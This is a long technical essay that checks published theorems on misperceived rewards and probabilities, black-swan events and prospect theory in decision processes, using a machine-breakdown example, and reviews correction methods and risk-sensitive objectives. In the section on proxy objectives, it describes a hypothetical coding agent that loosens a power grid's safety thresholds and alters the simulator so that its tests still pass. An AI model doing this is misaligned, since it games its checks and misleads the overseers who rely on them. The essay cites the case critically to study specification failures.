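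Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = r(s, a) − r(s, b) + γ [P(1 | s, a) − P(1 | s, b)] D.

Lee and colleagues set every reward before the last step to zero, so the first two terms on the right disappear. The better action is the one more likely to lead to the better state. If w is increasing, it preserves the order of these probabilities, so the person chooses the better action.

The statement of the theorem does not mention the zero rewards, and the published proof cites them through a broken cross-reference. Without them, the theorem is false. Suppose that the operator's distortion is

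w(p) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

This curve satisfies all the rules for losses and crosses the diagonal at one half. It shrinks the breakdown probability of 0.0001 to about one in 100 million. Let the machine run for two steps without discounting, starting in the running state. The operator should always run fast on the last step, because a breakdown would then come too late to matter. Only the first action is in question:

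| First action | True value | Perceived value |
|---|---|---|
| normal | 1 + 1.2 = 2.2 | 2.2 |
| fast | 1.2 + 0.9999 × 1.2 − 0.0001 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 | 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.0001 ≈ 2.4 |

The operator starts at fast speed, which loses 0.8 on average. The theorem still fails if the rewards are distorted as well. The rules require small losses to look larger than they are, but making every loss look twice as large lowers the perceived value of starting fast by only 0.0001. The operator makes the same choice under any curve that gives the breakdown a weight below about one in 50,000.

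The breakdown is not an S-black swan, because this curve rises everywhere and the operator does not regard the breakdown as impossible. Misperception alone can therefore lead a person to make a serious mistake in an unchanging world, even without an S-black swan.

In their earlier version, Lee and colleagues justify the zero rewards as standard practice, since the rewards of a run can be added up and given as a single reward at the end. The final state must then record what happened during the run. If the operator runs fast on the last step, the machine's total can be 2.2, 2.4 or −9,998.8. The new model therefore needs at least three final states, and Theorem 2 no longer applies to it.

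The theorem is correct when early rewards are zero, but the proof skips a step. It assumes that a person who will make the right choices later must also rank the two states correctly now. This doesn't follow in general, but it does here because a state's rank depends only on its best chance of leading to the better state, and w preserves the order of those chances too.

Even the corrected theorem requires w to be strictly increasing, but S-black swans exist only where w is flat, so the theorem does not cover the people whom the definition describes. For example, under the curve that gives zero weight to any loss with a probability of up to one in 1,000, an operator who receives all the pay at the end sees no difference between a 0.0001 chance of finishing with a broken machine and no chance. The operator may then choose either speed.

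Lee and colleagues interpret Theorem 2 to mean that finding the best action in a small state space takes relatively little information. The machine is a counterexample because its operator needs to know whether it breaks down once in 10,000 steps or more rarely than once in 50,000.

### Three states

By Theorem 3, distorted probabilities can change the best policy in a decision process with two steps and three states, even if the person perceives every reward correctly and all rewards come at the end.

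With two possible outcomes, only the chance of the worse one matters. With three, one action may have a smaller chance of the worst outcome but a larger chance of the middle one, so the person has to weigh one chance against the other. Let the final rewards be r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ r₃. Let c₁ be the probability of the worst outcome and c₂ the probability of either the worst or the middle one. The expected reward is

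r₃ − c₁ (r₂ − r₁) − c₂ (r₃ − r₂).

The person replaces c₁ and c₂ with w(c₁) and w(c₂). They will rank every pair of actions correctly for all possible rewards only if w changes both probabilities in the same proportion, and the only curve that always does so is w(p) = p. Any other curve reverses the ranking for some choice of probabilities and rewards. Lee and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing ratios, and that part of their algebra is correct.

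Their insurance example shows the reversal if the premium is 5 instead of 15. The three final states are a loss of 1,000, a premium of 5 and no cost. Going without insurance costs 10 on average, so the person should buy the policy. Under the curve used above, a 1% risk has a weight of about 0.0001, so the expected loss looks like 0.1 and the person declines. The machine with three possible totals is another example.

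The theorem shows only what can happen. When a single chance event leads to one of three final outcomes, and one action has both a lower c₁ and a lower c₂ than another, every strictly increasing w ranks the two correctly. For example, any operator who could still perceive the difference would favor a free inspection that made a breakdown less likely on a single risky step. Over several steps the ranking can fail, because the person distorts each risk separately. Under the curve used above, a single 15% risk of a loss has a weight of about 0.030. Two successive 10% risks of the same loss have a combined weight of only about 0.024, although the true combined risk is 19%.

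### From possible errors to inevitable ones

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, use these results to argue that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex AI systems. Both are among the authors of the original theorems. They measure failure by the robustness gap:

Δ = V(π\*) − V(π†).

Here π\* is the truly best policy, π† is the best policy in the perceived MDP, and V is the true value of each. Under their definition, a black swan event occurs when Δ is large. The definition applies to a whole policy instead of a state-action pair. It also doesn't require the event to be rare, so it would cover a person who overestimated the pay for an ordinary job and lost heavily every day.

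In Theorem 3.2, Jin and Lee combine Theorems 1 and 2 and claim that Δ is zero whenever there are two states or T = 1. They do not state the assumption about zero early rewards, but the theorem needs it, because Δ is 0.8 for the two-step machine. This machine is also a counterexample to the claim about T = 1 as written, because Jin and Lee add up rewards from step 0 to step T, so T = 1 means two rewards. In the talk, Lee and colleagues stop at step T − 1, so T = 1 means one reward.

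Jin and Lee state in Theorem 3.3 that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct distorted probabilities and rewards that make a catastrophically bad policy look best. This theorem does not require early rewards to be zero, since allowing other rewards only gives more ways to build an example. But "any" is too strong, because if every action always gives a reward of 1, all policies are equally good and no misperception can do harm.

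The theorem also allows more freedom in distortion than the two-state result. Someone who can choose the perceived rewards freely can produce a disaster in a single step by making a large loss look like a gain. The contrast between simple and complex environments therefore comes partly from which distortions each result permits. The perceived probabilities raise another problem, because Jin and Lee apply w to each transition probability separately. Under the curve used above, probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become about 0.06, 0.16 and 0.5, which add up to about 0.71, so the result is not a valid MDP unless one rescales them.

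Even a corrected Theorem 3.3 would not prove that disasters are inevitable, because a harmful misperception that can be constructed is not necessarily one that anybody has. A person who perceives everything correctly has Δ = 0 in every environment. Jin and Lee rely on observation to argue that people do have such misperceptions. They note that AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, so at least some of them must be wrong, and that attackers keep finding methods that experts had thought impractical. These are reasons to expect errors in people's models, but they don't show how many of the errors will be catastrophic, and the theorems can't show this either.

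### More data and the perception gap

Theorem 4 is the main theoretical result. It combines a claim about what data can correct with a claim about what they can't.

The claim about what data can correct is that, for any policy, the value estimated from records of the perceived world converges to the policy's perceived value. This is right if rewards have a limit, w is continuous and the observed frequencies settle down. The proof also gives a rate for independent samples. After t recorded rewards, the probability of an error larger than e is at most

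4 exp(−t e² / 2c²).

The constant c is the larger of two products, one for gains and one for losses. Each is the steepest slope of w multiplied by the size of the largest perceived reward. For the machine with a reward limit of 10,000, correct perception of gains, the fitted value function for losses and the curve with a flat stretch, c is about 11,200. The bound then requires about 110 billion steps for 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1, which is correct but extremely loose.

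Lee and colleagues mistakenly use the slope of the gains curve at its flattest point instead of its steepest. Tversky and Kahneman's gains curve becomes infinitely steep near zero, so the corrected method gives no convergence rate for it. The convergence itself does not depend on the rate.

The claim about what data can't correct is a lower bound on the gap between a policy's perceived value V† and its true value V:

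|V† − V| = Ω( [(R_max − R_bs) ε_min − R_bs ε] × (R_max − R_bs) × C / R_max² ).

The symbol Ω means "at least some positive constant times". R_max is the largest possible loss, R_bs is the size at which a loss becomes high-risk, and C is the amount by which such a loss must be underestimated. The probability of an S-black swan lies between ε_min and the rarity cut-off ε.

The bound is informative only if the expression in square brackets is positive, since an absolute value is never negative. Because ε_min is smaller than ε by definition, the bracket can be positive only if R_max − R_bs is larger than R_bs. This means that R_bs must be less than half of R_max, so the black-swan range must cover more than half of the loss range.

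For the machine, with the fitted value function and C = 2,000, the black-swan range runs from about 8,370 to 10,000. If ε is 0.001 and ε_min is 0.0001, the bracket is about −8.2 and the whole expression is about −0.27, so the theorem shows only that the gap is at least some negative number.

Choosing C = 500 lowers the start of the range to about 3,330. The bracket is then positive if ε is below about 0.0002. With ε = 0.00015, the expression is about 0.006, although the machine's actual gap is close to 1 per step.

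Several steps in the proof are also doubtful:

- Lee and colleagues replace the true value with the value that a person with safe perception would assign. But an operator with Tversky and Kahneman's curves has safe perception and values a fast step at about −11.7, whereas its true average is 0.2.
- They use ε to limit the probability of ordinary losses, though nothing in the model makes ordinary losses rare.
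- They assert, without deriving it, that errors caused by w offset at most a fraction of the errors caused by u.

A simpler argument gives a usable bound. Suppose that a person gives every S-black swan zero weight and perceives everything else correctly. The gap per step is then the total loss that the person leaves out:

gap = Σ d^π(s, a) × |r(s, a)|, summing over all S-black swans.

Each of these losses is larger than C, because the perceived loss is at least zero. Each also has a visitation probability of at least ε_min, so with N of them the gap is at least N × ε_min × C. For the machine, this bound is 0.0001 × 2,000 = 0.2, and the actual gap is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1. In a footnote, Jin and Lee cite the original theorem for a bound of ε_min × C without the subtracted term. That bound does not follow from the published formula, but it follows from this argument if there are no other misperceptions.

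The general lesson about data also survives. The table compares the errors in the average value of a fast step for an operator with accurate records and for one whose control program discards breakdown readings:

| Fast steps recorded | Typical error with accurate records | Error with discarded readings |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

The operator with accurate records needs 100 times as much data to reduce the error tenfold.

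### When a wrong value leads to a wrong choice

Theorem 4 is about the value of one given policy, although Lee and colleagues describe it in the talk as a limit on how closely an agent can approximate the true optimal policy. An agent can misjudge a policy's value and still choose well. If running fast earned 2.1 per step, an operator who ignored breakdowns would overestimate its value by 1 but would still be right to run fast, because the true average of 1.1 is higher than the average at normal speed.

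Conversely, an operator can wrongly choose a policy whose value gap is practically zero. Suppose the operator ignores breakdowns and also perceives every gain as one-sixth of its size, which the rules for u allow. Fast running at the original reward of 1.2 then seems to earn 0.2 per step, which is its true average, so it has almost no value gap. But normal speed seems to earn only 0.17, so the operator still chooses to run fast.

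Jin and Lee connect value errors to choices in Corollary 3.4. Suppose that the person misjudges the truly best policy by at most ε\* and the chosen policy by at least c†. Suppose also that the chosen policy seems better than the truly best one by at most δ†. Then

Δ ≥ c† − (δ† + ε\*).

In the proof, Δ is the sum of three differences: the error about the best policy, the apparent advantage of the chosen policy, and the error about the chosen policy. If the error about the chosen policy is larger than the other two differences combined, they cannot cancel it.

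An operator who ignores breakdowns but perceives everything else correctly has ε\* = 0, since normal speed earns 1, as the operator expects. The operator overestimates the value of running fast by 1, so c† = 1, and sees an advantage of 0.2 in doing so, so δ† = 0.2. The corollary gives a loss of at least 0.8 per step, and the operator loses exactly that amount. The corollary does not depend on the number of states, on prospect theory or on any rule about distortion curves, but applying it requires knowing the true value of the chosen policy.

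### How long until the event

Theorem 5 is meant to give the number of steps after which an agent will have encountered an S-black swan with probability at least δ. The published condition is

t ≥ log(δ / p_min) / log(1 − p_max) + 1.

Here p_min and p_max are limits on the probability of an S-black swan at each step. Lee and colleagues print the same formula for both, but their proof shows that p_min should contain ε_min instead of ε. With C = 2,000 and the other values used above, the limits for the machine are about 0.000008 and 0.00008. The true probability, 0.0001, is above the upper limit. The formulas scale the probability by the share of the loss range that counts as high-risk, as if losses of every size were equally common.

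The larger problem is the direction of the inequality. The proof starts from the probability that the first encounter comes at exactly step h, which is (1 − p)^(h−1) × p, and requires this to be at least δ. Taking logarithms gives

log δ ≤ (h − 1) log(1 − p) + log p.

Dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative, reverses the inequality, so the result should be an upper limit on h. Lee and colleagues keep it as a lower limit. For p = 0.0001 and δ = 0.95, their formula requires t to be at least about −91,585. This would mean that a single step is enough for a 95% chance of a breakdown, when the real chance is 0.01%.

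Correcting the direction alone does not help. The chance that the first breakdown comes at one particular step is never above p, so it can't reach 95% at any step. What matters is the chance of at least one breakdown within t steps. If each step carries the same independent probability p, the chance of no breakdown is (1 − p)^t, and the requirement becomes

1 − (1 − p)^t ≥ δ, and therefore t ≥ log(1 − δ) / log(1 − p).

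The inequality reverses here too, but both logarithms are negative, so the limit is positive. For the machine, it is 29,956 fast steps. If the operator runs fast on only one step in 100, chosen at random, the risk per step is one in a million and the wait is about 100 times as long:

| Chance of a breakdown per step | Steps for a 50% chance | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
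| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

The repair, which is the S-black swan itself, comes one step after the breakdown.

The machine's fast steps are exactly independent, but they would not be if parts wore out or breakdowns came in clusters. Lee and colleagues assume instead that the optimal policy can lead from any state to any other in one step. This assumption does not make steps independent, and the machine does not satisfy it. The truly best policy always runs the machine at normal speed, so the machine never breaks and the waiting time is infinite. The relevant policy is the one the agent follows, which is the best policy in the perceived world.

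A version of their assumption can replace independence. If the chance of the event on the next step is at least q, whatever has happened so far, then the chance of avoiding it for t steps is at most (1 − q)^t. The corrected formula, with q in place of p, therefore gives a number of steps that is enough.

Lee and colleagues treat the result as a guide to how often people should correct their perception. Even the corrected formula would schedule the correction too late for that purpose, because the breakdown has very probably happened by 29,956 fast steps. An operator who wants to keep the chance of a breakdown before the first correction below 5% can wait t steps, where t is the largest number for which 1 − (1 − p)^t is below 0.05. For the machine, t is 512. But the calculation requires p, and an operator who thinks a breakdown is impossible will set p to zero and conclude that no correction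 is ever needed.

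## Correcting misperceived rewards and probabilities

An operator who is sure that the machine cannot break has no reason to check, so the correction has to come from elsewhere. Lee and colleagues propose, as future work, moving the distortions u and w towards a safe perception, one that leaves no S-black swans, but they give no algorithm or experiment. Existing methods address parts of this problem. Some estimate the value that a distorted decision-maker sees, some infer distortions from choices, and others correct errors while a system is running.

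### What a correction has to change

Safe perception is a poor target because a correction can achieve it without changing behaviour. If training moves u halfway to the truth, the perceived repair bill rises from 7,450 to 8,725. The remaining gap of 1,275 is below the cut-off of 2,000, so the model no longer has an S-black swan. But an operator who gives breakdowns zero weight still runs the machine fast.

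Jin and Lee choose a better target, the identity functions u(r) = r and w(p) = p. Correcting an operator who ignores breakdowns requires changing w.

An engineer who has written the distortions into a program can easily correct them by deleting them. Correction is much harder when the distortions are in a person's judgement, or come from a filter that removed evidence before anyone saw it.

### Estimating a distorted value

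Most work that combines prospect theory with reinforcement learning keeps the distortion. Lee and colleagues cite *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* by Prashanth and colleagues (2016) and a 2018 paper by Jie and colleagues, which estimate a policy's prospect-theory value and then look for the policy that maximises it. Applied to single rewards, the estimate takes three steps:

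1. Follow the policy and record n rewards.
2. Sort the losses from worst to smallest, and give the i-th worst the weight w(i/n) − w((i − 1)/n). Weight the gains in the same way from the best downwards, using the curve for gains.
3. Multiply each perceived reward u(r) by its weight and add up the results.

(Lee and colleagues' integral version of this formula has a sign error. It asks how often the perceived loss exceeds a positive number, but perceived losses are negative in their notation, so the loss term is always zero.)

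With Tversky and Kahneman's curves, 5,000 fast steps without a breakdown give an estimate of about 1.17 per step, compared with 1 for normal speed. One repair among the 5,000 rewards lowers the estimate to about −19.6. The curves make an operator who knows the odds extremely cautious, but they have no such effect on the 61% of operators who have not yet seen a breakdown, because their records contain no loss to overweight.

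To improve a policy, the two papers use simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, which randomly nudges all of the policy's parameters, estimates the value on either side of the current setting and moves towards the better side. Suppose that the only parameter is the share of fast steps, now 50%, and that the method compares 1,000 steps at 60% with 1,000 steps at 40%. The two runs contain 1,000 fast steps in total, so about 90% of comparisons include no breakdown and move the policy towards more fast steps. When there is a breakdown, it falls in the slower run about 40% of the time and pushes the policy the wrong way. The method still learns to slow down on average, because updates after a breakdown are thousands of times larger than the others, but breakdowns have to occur for it to do so.

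Another approach applies a utility function to the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it got. Lee and colleagues credit this form of Q-learning to Shen and colleagues (2014) and Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019). Suppose the repair bill falls on the same step as the breakdown, and the learner weights negative errors 2.25 times as heavily as positive ones. Its estimate for a fast step then settles at about −1.05 instead of the true average of 0.2.

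These methods are useful for predicting what people will do, or for serving people according to their own perceptions of rewards and probabilities. They don't correct misperceptions. Lee and colleagues note that the methods take u and w as given instead of learning them.

### Working back from choices

Correcting a person's distortions requires estimating them first. Inverse methods, such as the one in Ratliff and Mazumdar's *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, assume a family of curves, predict what a person with each curve would choose, and select the curve that best fits the person's actual choices. One could then invert the fitted curve, w, to recover the true probability from the weight a person gives it. For example, if a person gives a risk a weight of 0.040, and w assigns that weight to a probability of 1%, then the true probability is 1%.

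An analyst can't separate the value function u from the probability weighting function w using a single choice. Tversky and Kahneman's median student treated a 1% chance of losing $400 like a sure loss of $14. If the student's value function is linear, the 1% risk has a weight of 0.035, but if it has the fitted exponent of 0.88, the weight is about 0.052. To separate u from w, the analyst needs many choices with varied amounts and probabilities.

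There is far less evidence in a factory than in a laboratory. When an operator runs the machine fast, the choice shows only that the operator perceives the cost of breakdowns as below 0.2 per step. The operator may think that breakdowns are impossible or that repairs are cheap. The operator may also know the true figures but not have to pay for repairs, in which case there is no misperception to correct.

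Even a perfectly known w can't be inverted on the flat stretch that S-black swans require, because many true probabilities there have the same perceived probability. The invented curve, for example, turns every probability up to 0.001 into zero. An operator who perceives no chance of a breakdown could therefore have a machine that never breaks or one that breaks once in 1,000 fast steps. The true average reward for running fast could be anywhere from about −8.8 to 1.2, while normal speed earns 1, so inverting the curve can't tell the operator which speed to choose.

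People also disagree about whether u needs correcting at all. Records can show whether a probability is wrong, but how much a loss should matter is partly up to the person who bears it. Someone who hates losses twice as much as they enjoy equal gains may simply have that preference, and a program that "corrects" it would overrule them. The case for correction is much stronger when a person has the amount wrong, as when the operator expects a bill of 100 and gets one of 10,000.

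### Correcting a perceived state while a car is moving

Run-time correction already works in simulation for a different kind of error, mistaking one state for another. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) studies a simulated car that has to keep its lane and stay a safe distance behind another vehicle. One neural network detects the vehicle ahead in camera images, and another detects the lane. In fog and rain the networks make errors, and sometimes the vehicle isn't detected at all.

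To build the correction offline, Miao and colleagues drove the simulated car for three hours under 20 sets of weather conditions and collected about 5,000 pairs of network outputs and true states, the latter supplied by the simulator. They used these pairs to train a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries give different answers. Given an output from the original networks, it returns a set of states that could have produced that output. While the car drives, the system picks the riskiest state in the set from which safe control is still possible, and steers and brakes as though that state were the true one. If the networks estimate a gap of 20 metres and the candidates range from 12 to 25, the car behaves as though the gap were 12.

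Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe under three assumptions:

- A controller with perfect perception would keep the car safe.
- The true state is always in the set of candidates, which they call conformance.
- Any control action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe.

The tests combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them, which supports the first assumption. With the ordinary networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies and crashed or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made the car safe in 33 of those 45 and kept it safe in the original nine. The corrected cars took on average 2.8% longer than cars with perfect perception, so they did not achieve safety by driving very slowly or stopping.

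Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to breaches of conformance. On test data, the true state was among the candidates 91.2% of the time. But the choice of controller also mattered. Nine of the failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three had the same roads, weather and trained network.

The third assumption is also doubtful for steering. It makes sense for braking, since a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 12 metres is also safe at 25. For lane keeping, Miao and colleagues give distance from the centre of the lane as an example of risk. A car at the left edge has to steer right, but the same steering would take a car near the right edge out of its lane. So if the candidates lie on both sides of the centre, acting on the riskiest one can be a mistake.

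The method would help with the factory's control program, which treats any reading below −1,000 as a sensor fault. Such a reading could come from a healthy machine with a bad sensor or from a broken machine. A corrected program would assume the worse case and send someone to look. To build it, an engineer would need past readings paired with the machine's actual condition, recorded by some means other than the sensor. Conformance of 91.2% would also give no assurance about an event with a probability of one in 10,000, because all the rare cases could be among the 8.8% that the set misses.

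### Borrowing other machines' records

Outside information can also correct a probability before the first breakdown. Bayes' rule gives a simple way to combine it with an operator's own experience. Let the operator begin with a belief worth a breakdowns in a + b fast steps. (Statisticians call this a beta prior.) After n more fast steps with k breakdowns, the estimated probability is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

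Four operators have each run the machine fast for 5,000 steps without a breakdown:

| Starting belief | Estimated chance of a breakdown | Expected repair cost per fast step | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; uses the observed frequency | 0 | 0 | fast |
| Every failure rate equally likely (a = b = 1) | 1 in 5,002 | 2.0 | normal |
| Similar machines broke twice in 20,000 fast steps | 1 in 12,500 | 0.8 | normal |
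| Sturdier machines broke once in 1,000,000 fast steps | 1 in 1,005,000 | 0.01 | fast |

The second operator makes the right choice for a poor reason. This operator starts by assuming that every failure rate is equally likely, which implies an average of one breakdown every two steps. The operator would therefore need about 50,000 safe steps before running fast, and would probably never have begun. Anyone with the same assumption would reject almost any new machine, however reliable.

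The third operator has the best grounds. Two breakdowns elsewhere are limited evidence, but they keep the estimate well above the break-even point of one in 50,000. This operator would need 80,000 safe steps to change its decision.

Records from the wrong machines mislead the fourth operator, who starts with the wrong choice and keeps to it through repeated breakdowns because a million recorded steps outweigh them. If breakdowns come at the average rate, the estimate passes the break-even point only at the 24th breakdown, after repairs costing 240,000. The operator can't work out from the arithmetic whether the other machines are similar enough. That takes engineering knowledge, or at least a prior that allows for the chance that they are not.

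A belief of exactly zero is even worse. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well it predicts the data, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. Even a small nonzero prior can be corrected. Suppose an operator gives a 1% chance to the hypothesis that the machine breaks once in 10,000 steps, and 99% to the hypothesis that it never breaks. The operator will still run the machine fast, because normal speed is better only once the first hypothesis reaches 20%, but will learn the truth at the first breakdown instead of the 24th.

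### The cost of something that has never happened

All four operators knew that a repair costs 10,000. Suppose instead that an operator is unsure whether it costs 100 or 10,000. A record of 5,000 safe steps is equally probable under both costs, because no repair took place. By Bayes' rule, the operator's belief about the cost therefore stays the same, as it would after a million safe steps.

The main obstacle to self-correction is that an operator can use safe experience to limit the plausible probability of a breakdown, but not the size of the loss it would cause. After 5,000 safe steps, the operator can rule out, with 95% confidence, a breakdown rate above about one in 1,670 steps. But the choice of speed depends on the probability times the loss, so the operator's safe data can't settle it unless a smaller mishap or a warning sign indicates how large the loss would be.

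Jin and Lee similarly write that if a learning agent treats certain states as impossible, no amount of fine-tuning on data collected within its existing model will correct the error. The missing figure can come from a manufacturer's price list, an engineer's calculation or another factory's invoice. For AI systems, Jin and Lee suggest inviting outside testers and keeping a shared public register of failures, like the one software companies use for security flaws. They acknowledge that publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers, and that failure logs often contain private data.

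### Deliberate shocks

More broadly, Jin and Lee want developers to seek out failures by exposing systems to controlled shocks throughout deployment, and to use each surprise to revise the shared model. In a fast loop, the agent improves its policy within the current model, while in a slow loop, a community of researchers and developers updates the model itself, moving u and w towards the identity. A system counts as antifragile if its average shortfall from the best policy falls over time.

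A controlled shock, such as breaking one machine on purpose, can show an operator what a repair costs, which safe running can't. The shock costs 10,000, but if the operator gives up running fast as a result, the savings cover that amount within 12,500 steps. However, the operator doesn't learn how often machines break by themselves, so knowing the repair cost won't change the decision of an operator who still thinks that probability is zero.

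Jin and Lee don't say how far u and w should move after each surprise, and the size of the adjustment makes a large difference. Suppose an operator knows the repair bill, gives breakdowns zero weight at first, and after each one closes a tenth of the remaining gap between that weight and the true probability. Normal speed starts to look better to the operator once the weight reaches a fifth of the true probability, which takes three breakdowns, or about 30,000 fast steps on average. Closing a quarter of the gap each time would take only one breakdown. In both cases the correction begins after the first breakdown, which is too late if one repair would bankrupt the owner.

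To meet the objection that safety calls for caution rather than experiments, Jin and Lee would keep the usual safeguards and, as Jin proposed earlier, confine the shocks to simulations or to small trials from which a system can recover. This is sensible, but it leaves out failures that nobody thought to simulate. To the objection that frequent updates are already enough, they argue that patches address known threats while new threats appear faster than patches. This is a fair criticism of patching, but a programme of shocks has to keep up with the same threats.

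Their formal test is also weak. It requires the average shortfall to decrease, so a system with a terrible record passes if it improves slightly. It also requires the average shortfall within each model to grow more slowly than the number of attempts to improve the policy, which is true of any bounded shortfall. They say that the examples they cite, such as language benchmarks that improve models through rounds of adversarial questions, show "partial aspects" of antifragility. They call systematically shrinking the gap an open problem, because feedback about catastrophes is sparse.

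### How much information a safe objective needs

In the machine example, correcting the objective takes one number, the repair bill. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to supply in a far more complex world. In their model, the designer has true preferences over outcomes but gives the agent only a proxy reward, which plays a role similar to the distorted reward u(r). The agent knows its environment perfectly and picks the policy that maximises the proxy. They call an objective "consequentialist" if it depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about.

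One example is a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a blackout. A designer can forbid this trick once somebody has thought of it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

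Marklund and colleagues measure performance against two baselines. The first is the best value that a policy can achieve with no information about the world or the designer's wishes, which is useless but harmless, like an untrained robot falling over. The second is the value of maximising an objective that has nothing to do with those wishes, which they expect to be much worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. Theorem 1 then states that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if

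information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, q).

The information is the number of bits the proxy carries about the true preferences. The symbol p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for, and q is the second baseline plus half the standard deviation of its reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are, and it grows as q approaches zero. The factor 1/p appears because the designer's first safe outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many others as back-ups.

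If V† = 0.5, q = 0.001 and p is one in a million, D is about 4 bits and the proxy needs about 4 million bits. If q is one in a million and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 9 billion bits. A phone could store that many, but a person's choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so people would have to make at least 9 billion choices to supply them.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger amounts, millions or billions of terabytes, because a full record of one outcome might take up terabytes. Their formula supports this only if safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare. The formula depends on the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which is about 20 if one outcome in a million is safe.

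The theorem also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. But people generalise, so someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. This lowers the requirement if a group is easier to reach than any single outcome in it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that in some cases it is no easier.

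In their setting, random behaviour is safe and only a highly competent agent does great harm, whereas an operator who chooses the machine's speed by tossing a coin will eventually break it.

### When less capability helps

Because a capable agent exploits whatever the proxy gets wrong, Marklund and colleagues also consider holding the agent back. Their limited agent maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − divergence from the uninformed baseline.

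The number λ sets how hard the agent optimises. When λ is zero, the agent chooses at random among the policies that look best to someone with no information, and as λ grows it approaches full maximisation. Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) states that, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of a proxy and a λ above zero does better than the baseline, provided that the uninformed policies are not always equally good.

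Suppose the machine has six speeds, which yield rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 per step, and that only the fastest can break it. The proxy leaves out repairs, so the fastest speed appears to yield 1.2 when its true average is 0.2. The baseline is to pick a speed at random.

| Strength of optimisation (λ) | True average reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
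| unlimited | 0.20 |

A little optimisation helps because the proxy is right about five of the six speeds. The gain is small, and stronger optimisation soon destroys it. With only the original two speeds, a random choice earns 0.6 on average, and optimising the same proxy with any λ above zero earns less. In general, slight optimisation helps only if the proxy and the true reward tend to rise together across the baseline policies. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the designer may not have it, and the theorem provides no method for finding λ.

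Developers already limit optimisation in this way when they keep a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning, or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues note that such limits also cap how much good a system can do. Their bound applies only when the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, so it does not cover an agent that can ask the designer questions or revise its objective as feedback arrives. They leave open when these abilities would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

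## Objectives that give weight to the worst outcomes

Even with correct perception, maximising the mean return is the wrong aim if a single repair would bankrupt the owner. Several other objectives give more weight to bad outcomes, and they can score the same run very differently.

### Scoring 100 fast steps

As before, a run of 100 fast steps earns 120 or, with a probability of 0.995%, −9,880, ignoring repeat breakdowns. Raising the fast reward from 1.2 to 2.1 adds 90 to both totals. If G is the return, the main alternatives to the mean are:

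- Worst case: the lowest value of G that has a positive probability.
- Variance penalty: E[G] − λ Var(G), with λ > 0.
- Entropic risk, or exponential utility: (1/β) log E[exp(βG)], with β < 0.
- Value at risk (VaR) at level α: the α-quantile of G.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α: the largest value, over all z, of z − E[max(z − G, 0)]/α. This equals the average of the worst share α of outcomes.
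- Entropic value at risk (EVaR) at level α: the largest value, over all b > 0, of −(1/b) log(E[exp(−bG)]/α).

| Objective | 100 fast steps at 1.2 | 100 fast steps at 2.1 | 100 normal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20 | 110 | 100 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.0001 | −78 | 12 | 100 |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.0001 | −50 | 40 | 100 |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.001 | −5,300 | −5,200 | 100 |
| 5% VaR | 120 | 210 | 100 |
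| 5% CVaR | −1,870 | −1,780 | 100 |
| 5% EVaR | −7,550 | −7,460 | 100 |
| Worst case | −9,880 | −9,790 | 100 |

At a fast reward of 1.2, VaR is the only objective that favours fast running, so it does worse than the mean. This is because the breakdown has a probability below 5%, and VaR does not depend on how bad the outcomes below the quantile are. At 2.1, the mean also favours fast running, while the other objectives still favour normal speed.

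The worst case does not depend on probability. An operator who used it would refuse to run fast for any reward up to 101 per step, even if the machine broke down only once in a billion steps.

A variance penalty can give a rare disaster the same score as ordinary volatility. The fast run has a mean of about 20 and a standard deviation of about 992. A coin toss that wins 1,013 or loses 972 has the same mean and standard deviation, so it gets the same score, even though the fast run can lose ten times as much. The penalty also lowers the score when the variance comes from large gains. With λ = 0.0001, a run that always earns at least 100 and has a 1% chance of earning 20,000 more scores −96, while a guaranteed 100 scores 100.

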